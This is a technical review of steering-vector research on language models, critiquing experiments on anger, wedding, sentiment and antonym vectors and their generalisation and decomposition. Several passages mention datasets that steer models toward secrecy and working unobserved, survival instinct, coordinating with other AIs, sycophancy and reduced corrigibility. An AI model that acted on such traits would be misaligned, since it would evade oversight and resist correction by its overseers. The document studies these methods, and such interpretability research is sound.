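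Surprisingly, the base prompt still influences the output at a coefficient of 10. Before scaling, "Anger" minus "Calm" is about as long as the activations it is added to, so Turner and colleagues estimate that the scaled vector makes up around 90% of the result. But it is added at only two positions, "I" and "think". The model can continue from the intact "you're" while attention brings in the anger from the earlier positions. Similarly, when Ramesh and Li overwrote a single position, the earlier tokens still held the question.

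This may also explain why "Anger" minus "Calm" at a coefficient of 2,000 still gave readable text while a wedding vector at 100 broke the grammar, a difference the team left unexplained. The anger vector was added only to "Yesterday" and a comma, at the start of a prompt about a dead dog and a refused raise, so nearly all of that prompt stayed intact. The wedding vector came from a whole sentence and was added to most of "I went up to my friend and said".

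When the team added a wedding vector at the end of that prompt instead, the most likely next words were mostly "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". These words follow naturally from "wedding" but not from "said". At this position, where the model predicts the next word, the vector had mostly replaced the sentence's influence on the prediction.

### Anger from three depths

The "Anger" activation at layer 20 contains the results of twenty layers of processing. It also contains the word's embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for a token before any layer runs. If the embedding alone causes the effect, the method amounts to inserting a word. Turner and colleagues therefore recorded "Anger" minus "Calm" at three depths and added each version before layer 20.

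| Recorded before | Effect when added before layer 20 |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 (the embeddings) | Little or no extra anger |
| Layer 2 | Insults in some samples, "a very nice person" in others |
| Layer 20 | Angry completions |

They conclude that the layers in between produce most of the steering effect. However, activations get longer as they pass through the model, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2, so the vectors from earlier layers were also shorter. The team multiplied the layer-2 vector by about 2.9 to correct for this, which made it more effective, but still less effective than the layer-20 vector. They report no such correction for the embeddings, which may have failed only because they were too short. The layer-2 result also depended on the base prompt ending in "a", and "I think you're" alone would have shown little effect.

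The corrected layer-2 comparison is decent evidence that an almost unprocessed word isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out a better version of token injection. If the word "Anger" stood at that position, the model would have processed it for twenty layers by the point of the addition, and the addition supplies the result of that processing. The experiment therefore can't distinguish adding a concept from adding a word the model has already processed.

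Turner and colleagues also argue that because tokens are discrete, nobody can put three "wedding" tokens minus three spaces on top of the word "I". This is true of the input, but the vector could still have much the same effect as an unusually strong extra word.

### The word "weddings" in the prompt

A more direct test is to write the word into the prompt and compare. Turner and colleagues did this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. If the model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

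perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Each ratio below is the perplexity with the intervention divided by the perplexity without it, so a ratio under 1 means that the intervention improved prediction.

In the first condition, each sentence began with an extra space, and the experimenters added the vector for "weddings" minus a space at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. In the second, each sentence began with the word "weddings", and they added no vector.

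| | Vector at layer 16 | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding text | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated text | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The two methods perform almost equally well on wedding text. On unrelated text, the prompt's ratio of 1.132 means that a 20-token sentence becomes about twelve times less likely, while the vector does not make it less likely. Turner and colleagues call this good evidence that the vector works at least partly by a different mechanism.

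But the two conditions are more alike than they look. Before layer 0, each position holds only its token's embedding and a code for its place in the text. Adding "weddings" minus a space to a position that already holds a space gives

space + (weddings − space) = weddings

At layer 0 with a coefficient of 1, Activation Addition is therefore exactly the same as writing the word into the prompt. The table compares one word inserted at two layers.

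That helps explain the harm to unrelated text. Starting a sentence about freight with "weddings" makes it strange, and when the word is in the prompt, every layer processes the strange sentence. When the vector is added at layer 16, the first sixteen layers process the sentence normally. Consistent with this, a sweep over layers found that additions before layer 9 also made sentences about the shipping industry harder to predict, while additions at layers 10 to 17 made the wedding sentences easier to predict without harming the shipping ones.

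It is unclear which text these four ratios come from. The team first reported them for sentences that GPT-4 had written about the wedding and shipping industries, but Turner and colleagues list OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as the source.

A late insertion has a practical advantage over a stray word at the front of a prompt, but nobody would prompt a model that way. The researchers' further claim that steering can produce text no prompt elicits needs separate evidence.

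### Counting wedding words

Turner and colleagues tested the "weddings" vector on text that GPT-2-XL generated itself. They added the vector to the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", trying one layer at a time, and checked the completions for nine wedding-related words, including "bride" and "honeymoon". Layer 6 worked best, with over 90% of completions containing at least one of the words, compared with about 2% without steering.

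This large effect shows control over the topic but not a combination of concepts, because a completion that drops the friend and lists bridal shops would count as a success. The researchers also chose a favourable prompt, to give GPT-2-XL an opportunity to bring up weddings.

The exact word may also matter. In another test at layer 6, with the same prompt and coefficient, the team used the singular "wedding" and counted an average of 0.70 wedding words per completion, so at most 70% of the completions contained one. Either the plural works better by at least 20 percentage points, or the completions in the second test were shorter.

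The effects on other topics were smaller. Turner and colleagues made single-word vectors for several topics, added them to the prompt "Did you know that" with a coefficient of 2, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each completion was related to the topic. Relevance rose by 5 to 20% on every topic except art. With 100 completions per condition, a rise from 10% to 15% is about one standard error, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

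Changes in the probabilities of individual words are more informative. Across 500 web documents, the wedding vector raised "bride" the most, to about five times its usual probability, and "wedding" to just under three times. The vector therefore seems to promote a topic more than copy a token, although "OG" and "08" were also among the ten words it raised most. A fixed list of boosted words could have the same effect. On the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", "wedding" contributed over thirty times as much to the KL divergence as the second-largest contributor.

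One experiment suggests that a steering vector's effect depends on the base prompt, if only because it is easier to raise the probability of a word that already fits. Turner and colleagues added a growing share of the wedding vector's 1,600 numbers, starting from the first. With the friend prompt, wedding words appeared early and peaked when 70% of the numbers had been added. With five other prompts, they appeared only from about 60% onwards.

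### Changing the tone of a film review

Film reviews are closer to a test of combination, because a good continuation has to stay with the film and reverse the verdict. Turner and colleagues steered two larger models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion), with "Love" minus "Hate". A classifier judged the sentiment. The researchers measured relevance by turning the review and its continuation into vectors and taking their cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point the same way. They measured fluency by another model's perplexity on the text, where lower is better. These are the results for negative reviews:

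| | Positive continuations | Relevance to the review | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 44.5% | 0.423 | 9.4 |
| OPT, steered | 56.4% | 0.363 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 41.7% | 0.426 | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3, steered | 66.9% | 0.275 | 15.2 |

The vector changes the tone, but it also moves the text away from the review. Some of this is unavoidable, since praise resembles a hostile review less than further hostility would. But the drop of about a third in LLaMA-3 suggests that many continuations stopped discussing the film. These averages don't show how often a single continuation both changed its tone and stayed on the film.

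Turner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results for this task and for reducing toxicity, where the same vector lowered OPT's score from 0.134 to 0.112. They later withdrew the claim. Stronger methods had appeared, and on a second set of toxic posts the vector lowered toxicity only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

A weaker addition does less damage. The wedding vector had a negligible effect on nearly 30,000 factual prompts, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. This is encouraging for steering a model without breaking it, but it is evidence that the two contents do not interfere with each other, not that they combine.

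### French, geese and lower-case anger

About an hour of attempts failed to produce a vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French. With the natural candidate, "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", the model wrote "The 'appelle' is a mare", treating a piece of the French phrase as an unfamiliar English noun. Token injection predicts this result, which is hard to explain if the vector held "speak French" as a concept. However, GPT-2-XL was trained mostly on English, so it may not have learned much French to begin with.

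The goose experiment tried to add a rule. The positive prompt was "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHHH", and the negative prompt was "I can say goose". Turner and colleagues added the difference at layer 10, with a coefficient of 7, to a sentence about the birds in New York's parks that ended with "geese". If the vector had worked, the phrase would have come next. Instead, the text broke down into fragments, including "heeee-oh I'm gonna die". The long vowel may echo the scream, but the output did not preserve the rule's link between the word and the phrase.

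The goose example tests integration better than any of the wedding experiments, because a rule has to connect a trigger with a response, while a topic can influence a text anywhere. The method failed this test. But the example lacks a comparison with an ordinary prompt, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model without instruction training might well have ignored the same rule in plain English.

Of the failures, lower-case "anger" is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a concept vector. "Anger" minus "Calm" works at a coefficient of 10, but the lower-case version has little effect. The researchers checked whether the lower-case vector was too short, and concluded that its length couldn't explain the difference. A direction for anger should hardly depend on a capital letter. GPT-2 splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er" but treats the lower-case word, with a space before it, as one token, so the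 two vectors also cover different positions. Whatever the reason, the vector that works contains something more specific than the meaning of the word.

The capitalised version failed on Llama-1-13B, which continued "I think you're" with "a very lucky person" despite the anger vector. Turner and colleagues report that two other vectors also failed to replicate on this model, one meant to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and one meant to make it avoid talking about injuries. The love and praise vectors worked. They reused the layers and coefficients from GPT-2-XL, so better settings might have made some of the failed vectors work. The wedding results did replicate on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

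### Words from the steering prompt

Some apparent successes also look like words inserted from the steering prompt. One vector subtracted "I talk about people getting hurt" from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt". The base prompt describes a rock flying towards a child and ends with "and so sadly the rock". The rock hits him in the head in the unsteered completion, but in the steered one it "was never talked about" and people "didn't talk about it". The vector was meant to produce a story without an injury, but GPT-2-XL instead wrote about not talking.

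Another vector, "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly", made the model continue the friend prompt with "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode". The researchers were surprised that the phrase appeared in the output even though they added the vector at layer 20.

The position-by-position subtraction probably explains part of it, because "do not" pushes every later word two places along:

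| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | I | talk | about | weddings | constantly | (space) | (space) |
| Subtracted | I | do | not | talk | about | weddings | constantly |

Only "I" cancels in the subtraction, so the vector contains differences such as "talk" minus "do" and "weddings" minus "talk", rather than a clean difference between talking and not talking about weddings. It is less strange that the prompt's wording turns up in the output when so much of it is left in the vector.

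The Eiffel Tower prompts, by contrast, are identical up to the last word: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". Everything before that word cancels exactly, leaving "Rome" minus "France", as the model processes them at the end of that sentence. Adding this vector to "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" produces "the Vatican". The model has used Rome to complete the base prompt, but it might also have written "the Vatican" if the prompt had said "the eiffel tower in Rome".

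The best example of a vector adding a concept comes from Turner and colleagues, who subtracted the activations for a space from those for "Bush did 9/11 because" and added the result at layer 23 with a coefficient of 1. The model then continued "Barack Obama was born in" with "a secret CIA prison", which shares no words with the steering prompt. A secret prison fits a conspiracy theory and is also a place where someone could be born, so the continuation depends on both texts. By the standard used for the FLAN-T5 examples, this is possible integration.

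It is also the closest of these examples to a mixing prompt. The experimenters subtracted only a blank, the coefficient was 1, and the steering prompt was long enough to cover nearly all of the base prompt, so the model couldn't keep the two texts at separate positions. But it is only one completion, the best of three. Conspiracy theories about Obama's birthplace were common online, so GPT-2-XL may have needed little steering to produce one. Counting how often this happens in a few hundred completions, and comparing that with the count when the phrase is written into the prompt, would show how much the addition contributed.

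### "Love" and "wedding" in the same run

The researchers also tried using two vectors at once, "Love" minus "Hate" at layer 6 and "wedding" minus a space at layer 15, both with a coefficient of 5. They wrote that "This works sometimes" and reported that the pair makes completions of "I hate you because" more loving and completions of "I went up to my friend and said" more about weddings.

Those are two different prompts, and we can't tell from the description whether the hate prompt led to any talk of weddings, or whether the talk about weddings became more loving. The description includes no completions or counts. It supports only the claim that each vector can still have its own effect while the other is present.

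The team inferred from this that the model has love and wedding directions that compose with each other, at least in certain contexts, but acknowledged that the tests were brief. Turner and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from single contrast pairs, and say that being able to add separate runs together is evidence for "compositional representations". If this term means only that the model stores properties as parts that can vary independently, coexistence is the right kind of evidence, though there is very little of it here. For integration, the later layers would also have to produce something that depends on both parts.

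Love and weddings are also a poor pair for testing whether steering vectors combine concepts. Writing about weddings is usually affectionate anyway, so a loving wedding could come from the wedding vector alone. A better test would use anger and weddings. An experimenter could take one neutral prompt and generate 200 completions in each of four conditions: no vector, anger only, wedding only, and both. If the combined condition produced angry text 40% of the time and wedding text 50% of the time, and the two occurred independently, about 20% of completions would contain both. A rate well above 20% would suggest that the effects are linked. Readers would still have to check whether the anger was part of the wedding scene, as with a furious bride, because a wedding notice followed by an unrelated insult would also count as containing both.

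## Whether a steering vector keeps its meaning on new inputs

If a vector encodes anger, its effect shouldn't depend on a capital letter, as it did for GPT-2-XL, or much on which sentence it is added to. An experimenter can test this by making a vector from one set of texts and adding it to many others, which it should push the same way if it encodes a concept. The new texts can change the question, the instructions around it, or the whole format (free text instead of multiple choice, or French instead of English).

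A steering vector that works only in its original format, such as multiple-choice questions, probably contains some of that format along with the concept. Adding it to a different prompt would then add both, so a failed blend would be weak evidence about whether the concepts could have combined.

### Forty behaviours with shuffled answer letters

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran this test on 40 datasets, each about one behaviour or opinion. They made their vectors from multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues had done. One question is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B. They randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so that the average wouldn't just be the difference between "A"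 and "B".

They then added the vector at the last token of new questions, with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. For each multiplier they took the model's raw score (logit) for the letter that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other letter:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits m against the multiplier. With a slope of 2, raising the multiplier from 0 to 1 takes a model that was undecided between the two letters to an 88% probability of choosing the one that matches the behaviour. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

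Steerability varied a lot between questions in the same dataset. On questions about accepting a neutral change to the model's goals, the steerability slopes formed one wide cluster around a fairly high value. On questions about preferring short-term rewards, they formed two clusters, and in some datasets with two clusters, one cluster was negative. Several vectors pushed the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The researchers repeated their search for the best layer on the worst datasets and got the same layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

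How well a steering vector works on a given input depends partly on which answer option stands for the behaviour. For some datasets the vector works better when the behaviour is option A, and for others when it is option B. "Yes" also tends to be easier to steer towards than "No". These two factors account for much of the variation on some datasets, but on others most of it remains unexplained.

A vector that only makes "A" more likely could produce two clusters. It has a positive slope when A stands for the behaviour and a negative slope when B does, so it pushes half of the questions the wrong way. Randomising the letters should cancel this component, but it cancels exactly only if the letters contribute the same amount on every question. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, C always meant "expected", so the vector's dependence on the letter was unsurprising. Here the letters still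 had an effect even though the researchers had balanced them.

The successes are more informative about combination. To push towards the behaviour in every question, the later layers have to use the vector together with the list of options, because neither alone determines the right letter. Consistent success is therefore modest evidence that the model can apply an added property to a particular prompt, which it couldn't do if the vector only boosted a fixed list of words.

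### Changing the instructions around a question

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors made from the original prompts worked on altered ones. For the dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, they inserted "You believe you are being watched by humans", or the opposite, either as the system message (the standing instructions to a chat model) or before the user's question. In other runs, they made the vector from prompts with one instruction and tested it on questions with the opposite one.

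Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer when the prompts were altered. The rank correlation between steerability on the original and altered prompts was 0.89 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, where 1 would mean that the datasets kept exactly the same order. But rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, and steerability was lower on average with the altered prompts, particularly for Qwen.

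To measure the loss for a single vector, the researchers divided its steerability on the altered prompts by that of a vector made from those prompts. The ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, although its correlation with the difference in behaviour was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a problem for steering, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't already do.

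These changes are also fairly small. Adding a sentence leaves the question, the two options and the answer letters in place, so a vector that depends on the multiple-choice format can still pass.

Some vectors carry over to very different tasks. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports scores for language vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Vectors made from a task about whether one sentence follows from another raised the score on maths problems from 73.6 to 77.0, slightly more than vectors made from the maths problems themselves (76.5). In a separate comparison across languages, the vector for the right language averaged 65.9, while random vectors averaged 62.4 and vectors for the most distant language 62.1. So the choice of language matters, and a good part of the vector is apparently independent of the task. But language affects nearly every word, which probably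 makes it easier to isolate than a preference for short-term rewards.

### Several vectors for one behaviour

Another version of the test keeps the behaviour the same and changes the prompts used to make the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. Each type used an answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination of these. The test questions always had the same plain format.

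On average, steering vectors of all seven types pushed Llama-2-7B-Chat in the right direction, and no type was clearly best. But the model still shifted the wrong way, if only slightly, on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector with no systematic effect would also shift the model the wrong way on about half the questions, so the 50% figure is better evidence of a useless vector than of a reversed one.

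The vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (nearly a right angle) to 0.86 (about 31 degrees). Sampling noise can't explain this, because resampling 200 or more examples of one prompt type gave almost the same vector each time (a cosine above 0.99). Part of the gap arises because a model that has just read an answer letter is predicting the text after it, while a model that hasn't is still predicting the letter, so their activations also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour.

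Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, got almost the opposite result. They had two language models write about two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as intellectual honesty and overclaiming. Both stories in a pair start from the same setup, and each concept appears in five languages and ten genres. The researchers presented the stories to Qwen3-8B in five ways, including as plain text, as a user's message and as the model's own reply. The vectors from these five presentations had average cosines of about 0.92 to 0.97 with each other.

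The two results are less contradictory than they look. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged activations over the words of the story after the first 50. Those words are the same in all five formats, and only the text around them changes. Braun and colleagues used a single activation at the end of the prompt, where a change of format makes the most difference. Averaging over long and varied texts is still a promising way to remove the effects of incidental wording.

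The story vectors also passed a harder test, in which one language was left out when making the vector. In that language, the vector's match with a story's activations still separated stories with the concept from stories with its opposite almost perfectly. The median chance that a story with the concept scored higher than one with its opposite was at least 99.7%. But recognising a concept is easier than estimating its direction precisely. With only eight stories on each side, the vectors could sort new stories quite well (81% to 93% on the same measure), but two vectors made from different sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

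When the researchers added the full vectors to replies to neutral prompts, an automatic judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best settings, the combined score averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 in three models. When Qwen3-8B was steered towards overclaiming and asked to explain why a user should choose it, it answered "I am the ultimate genius". The average scores show that the vectors generally work, but they could hide a minority of prompts on which the vectors fail or backfire, as the averages for the multiple-choice questions did.

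### Which behaviours steer well

Braun and colleagues could partly predict from the training pairs whether a vector would work. When the differences from individual pairs pointed in roughly the same direction as their average, the vector had a larger effect on new questions and moved fewer of them the wrong way. The average represented any one question poorly when the differences pointed in many directions.

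A second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The researchers projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along the line. If the means are at 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1, and many examples lie on the wrong side. Datasets with a high d′ were easier to steer.

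Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), extends this work and concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. That may be right, but scattered differences could also come from poor questions, or from a label that covers several behaviours. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both of their models (a rank correlation of 0.77). This fits either explanation, since both models might represent a behaviour in a way that a single direction can't capture, or the questions might be bad.

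### Antonyms in English, French and multiple choice

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) changed the format much more. It tested four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on seven relations between words, such as antonyms, synonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared as English examples, as examples in another language (usually French), and as English multiple-choice questions.

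They built two kinds of vector by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads. For a function vector, they chose the heads that make the model perform the task. To find these heads, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, so that "house" was paired with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". Then they replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. For a concept vector, they chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation, whatever the format, without considering the heads' effect on the answer. The top five heads for the two kinds of vector didn't overlap in any of the four models.

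Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from one format had an average cosine of 0.90 with each other even across different relations, so the format mattered much more than the relation. This isn't very surprising, because each vector was an average over prompts in one format, without subtracting a vector from opposite prompts. Averaging removes the individual words but keeps the format, and it would do the same for a mixing prompt.

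For the steering test, they wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations, and then a new word. Without steering, the models tend to continue with the French translation. The researchers added a vector for the first relation at the last token. When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B originally gave 49% to the start of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The antonym vectors raised these tokens the most, in percentage points:

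| Antonym vector made from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French examples | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", both French words for "sweet". So the function vector carried over French as well as the idea of an antonym. The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly carried over the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Across all four models, concept vectors had more consistent effects when the source format changed, while function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched.

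The best evidence of combination in these experiments comes from a variant with Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations. Here, concept vectors made from English antonyms pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The model combined the antonym relation from the vector with the word and language from the prompt.

But the prompt had already shown the model three antonyms. Concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples, so the researchers think these vectors can strengthen a task already in the prompt but can't introduce one. This is a serious limitation for mixing, which is meant to add something the base prompt lacks. In these tests, the vector that worked best across formats was choosing between two tasks already in the prompt. The vector that could start a task also reproduced the format of the prompts it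 was made from.

### Unwanted features from the contrast pairs

The choice of contrast prompts can let in features much less conspicuous than a bracket. Suppose someone wants a vector for positive sentiment and writes this pair:

- Positive: "I loved this film from the first scene to the last, and I've already told all my friends to see it."
- Negative: "I hated this film."

The sentences differ in sentiment, but the positive one is also about five times as long. Write s for the difference in sentiment, l for the difference in length and vᵢ for whatever else is peculiar to pair i. If every pair follows this pattern, the average is

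(1/n) · Σ (s + l + vᵢ) ≈ s + l.

Using more pairs reduces the peculiarities but not the effect of length. Added to a prompt about a hotel, the vector may produce reviews that are longer as well as kinder, and a sentiment classifier would detect only the change in sentiment. The obvious remedy is to write half of the pairs the other way round, with a long complaint and a short compliment. Those pairs contribute s − l, so the length cancels, but as with the answer letters, it cancels fully only if length has the same effect on the activations of praise and complaint.

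The same thing has happened with image generators. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction made from prompts in which young people were often women and old people were often men. Moving an image along that direction changed the person's gender as well as their age.

Experimenters can try to match everything except the concept. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs that differ by only one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". This removes the problem of length, but every positive sentence ends in the same word, so the average may include much about the word "happy" that is unrelated to happiness. The failure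 of lower-case "anger" suggests this is a real risk.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show that an unwanted feature can be badly misleading. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was asked whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it never answered "contradiction". It even answered that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". The researchers made a vector by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. When they added it only to questions with contradictions, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%.

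Getting a contradiction right almost always meant giving the label "contradiction", so the vector could have contained that label and only appeared to repair the model's logic. Yuan and Vlachos tested this by adding the vector to questions where the statement does follow, which the model had answered with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now labeled many of them contradictions too. They had added the vector at layer 13 of 16, where little processing remains before the answer, so this result may not apply to vectors in the middle layers. Researchers can easily check any vector this way, by adding it to inputs where the intended concept and the suspected feature call for different answers.

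### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a sentiment vector passes all of these tests, and on every new prompt the text becomes more positive by about the same amount. That would establish a stable effect, but it wouldn't establish what the vector contains. For a small addition, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

change ≈ c · J · v,

where v is the vector, c its coefficient, and J a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If some other vector u has no effect on the output, so that J · u = 0, then v and v + u have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that language models probably have many such directions, and that behaviour alone therefore can't single out one vector as the representation of a concept.

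They tested this on two models and five traits, including formality and sentiment, by adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector. On average, the trait scores changed by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. They also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors made from the same pairs by another method. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

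That last result is suspicious because two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 should push sentiment in opposite directions if both have a strong effect and their perpendicular parts make no difference. Either the perpendicular part of the second vector mattered, or neither vector changed sentiment much, in which case their agreement means little.

The algebraic argument doesn't depend on this experiment, but it is weaker for many inputs than for one. J changes with the prompt, so an extra component goes undetected only if it leaves the output unchanged on every prompt in the test, and a more varied test rules out more of these components. However, the component only has to leave unchanged what the experimenter measures. The vector made from long compliments and short complaints could raise a sentiment score on every prompt tested even if part of it represented length.

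## What is found when a steering vector is taken apart or read out

Tests on outputs can miss hidden components, so some researchers examine the vectors themselves. They either split a vector into parts and label each part, or add it to a model's activations and have a model describe the result. If a vector called "medicine" has several components, any of them might be what combines with the base prompt.

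### Splitting an activation with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. An encoder computes a strength for every direction, and a decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

f = σ(W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here a is the activation, f is the list of strengths and â is the reconstruction. Training sets the matrices W and the biases b so that â resembles a while few strengths are above zero. The function σ sets small or negative strengths to zero. Researchers call the directions features and often label them by looking at the texts that activate them, such as texts about weddings. The method assumes that an activation is a sum of such pieces. If a model represents a furious bride as something other than fury plus bride, the autoencoder will not capture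 that concept unless it has a separate feature for it.

A steering vector has the same form as an activation, so the obvious step is to feed it to a ready-made autoencoder. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why the result is misleading. They made a mean-difference vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B, from 340 contrast pairs. Then they decomposed it, along with a vector of zeros. Four features were among the top five for both:

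| Feature | Strength for corrigibility | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The zero vector adds nothing to the encoder's output, so these numbers come from the encoder's bias. The corrigibility vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation and hardly changes the numbers. Making it longer doesn't solve the problem, because the bias also compensates for the shared offset, which the subtraction has already removed.

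The ban on negative strengths causes more trouble. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should point away from those features. The autoencoder gives such features a strength of zero or substitutes other features for them. For instance, feature 14004 is active on the negative prompts. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either kind of prompt, but it points nearly the opposite way from 14004 (a cosine of −0.82), so it appears in the decomposition as if it were part of corrigibility.

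Neither problem affects the activation of a mixing prompt on its own, because that is an ordinary activation. The average of two prompts' activations also contains the offset exactly once, so an ordinary autoencoder might give a usable list of what an even mixture contains. The list could still be misleading if, as Ramesh and Li suspect, averages fall outside the activations a model normally produces.

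### Removing noise from concept vectors

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the results. That way, the autoencoder processes only ordinary activations, and the differences in strength can be negative.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use what amounts to this method, with a filter. They took six of the behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had studied and ran the examples through Llama-3.1-8B and an autoencoder with 131,072 features. For each behaviour, they kept the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples and set the rest to zero. They rebuilt the activations, added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and took the difference of means as usual. Because the decoder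 only adds, the plain vector is

v = Σ (f̄⁺ⱼ − f̄⁻ⱼ) · dⱼ + leftover,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and f̄ⱼ its average strength in each group. The filter drops the terms with the smallest differences.

The success rate is the increase, as a share of 50 prompts, in outputs that match the desired behaviour:

| Behaviour | Plain vector | 1,000 features | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
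| Coordinating with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 16% |

Zhao and colleagues compare the plain vector with the best of the four filtered ones, which does better on every behaviour except refusal. With a fixed number of features, the average gain is smaller. The plain vector averages 19.7%, and the filtered ones average 23.3%, 21.7%, 19.0% and 23.0%. The largest of these gains is 3.6 percentage points, or less than two prompts in fifty.

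Amplifying the discarded features generally made steering worse. So these features can do harm when large, but the table suggests they do little at their normal size. The filter also can't remove a consistent confound such as length, because its features would have some of the largest differences.

### The parts of a medical vector and an unsafe one

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid the mismatch by training the autoencoder on differences in the first place. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two depths each. Their medical vector compares answers to biomedical research questions with answers to general instructions, and their unsafe vector compares harmful replies with safe ones. The procedure has four steps:

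1. Record the activation at every token of the replies. Match each positive activation with the most similar negative one in its batch, and subtract. An activation holds information about both its token and its context, so a close match should cancel much of the token and leave the difference in context.
2. Train an autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, with about four active at a time, and its decoder has no bias, so every reconstruction is a sum of the 16 directions.
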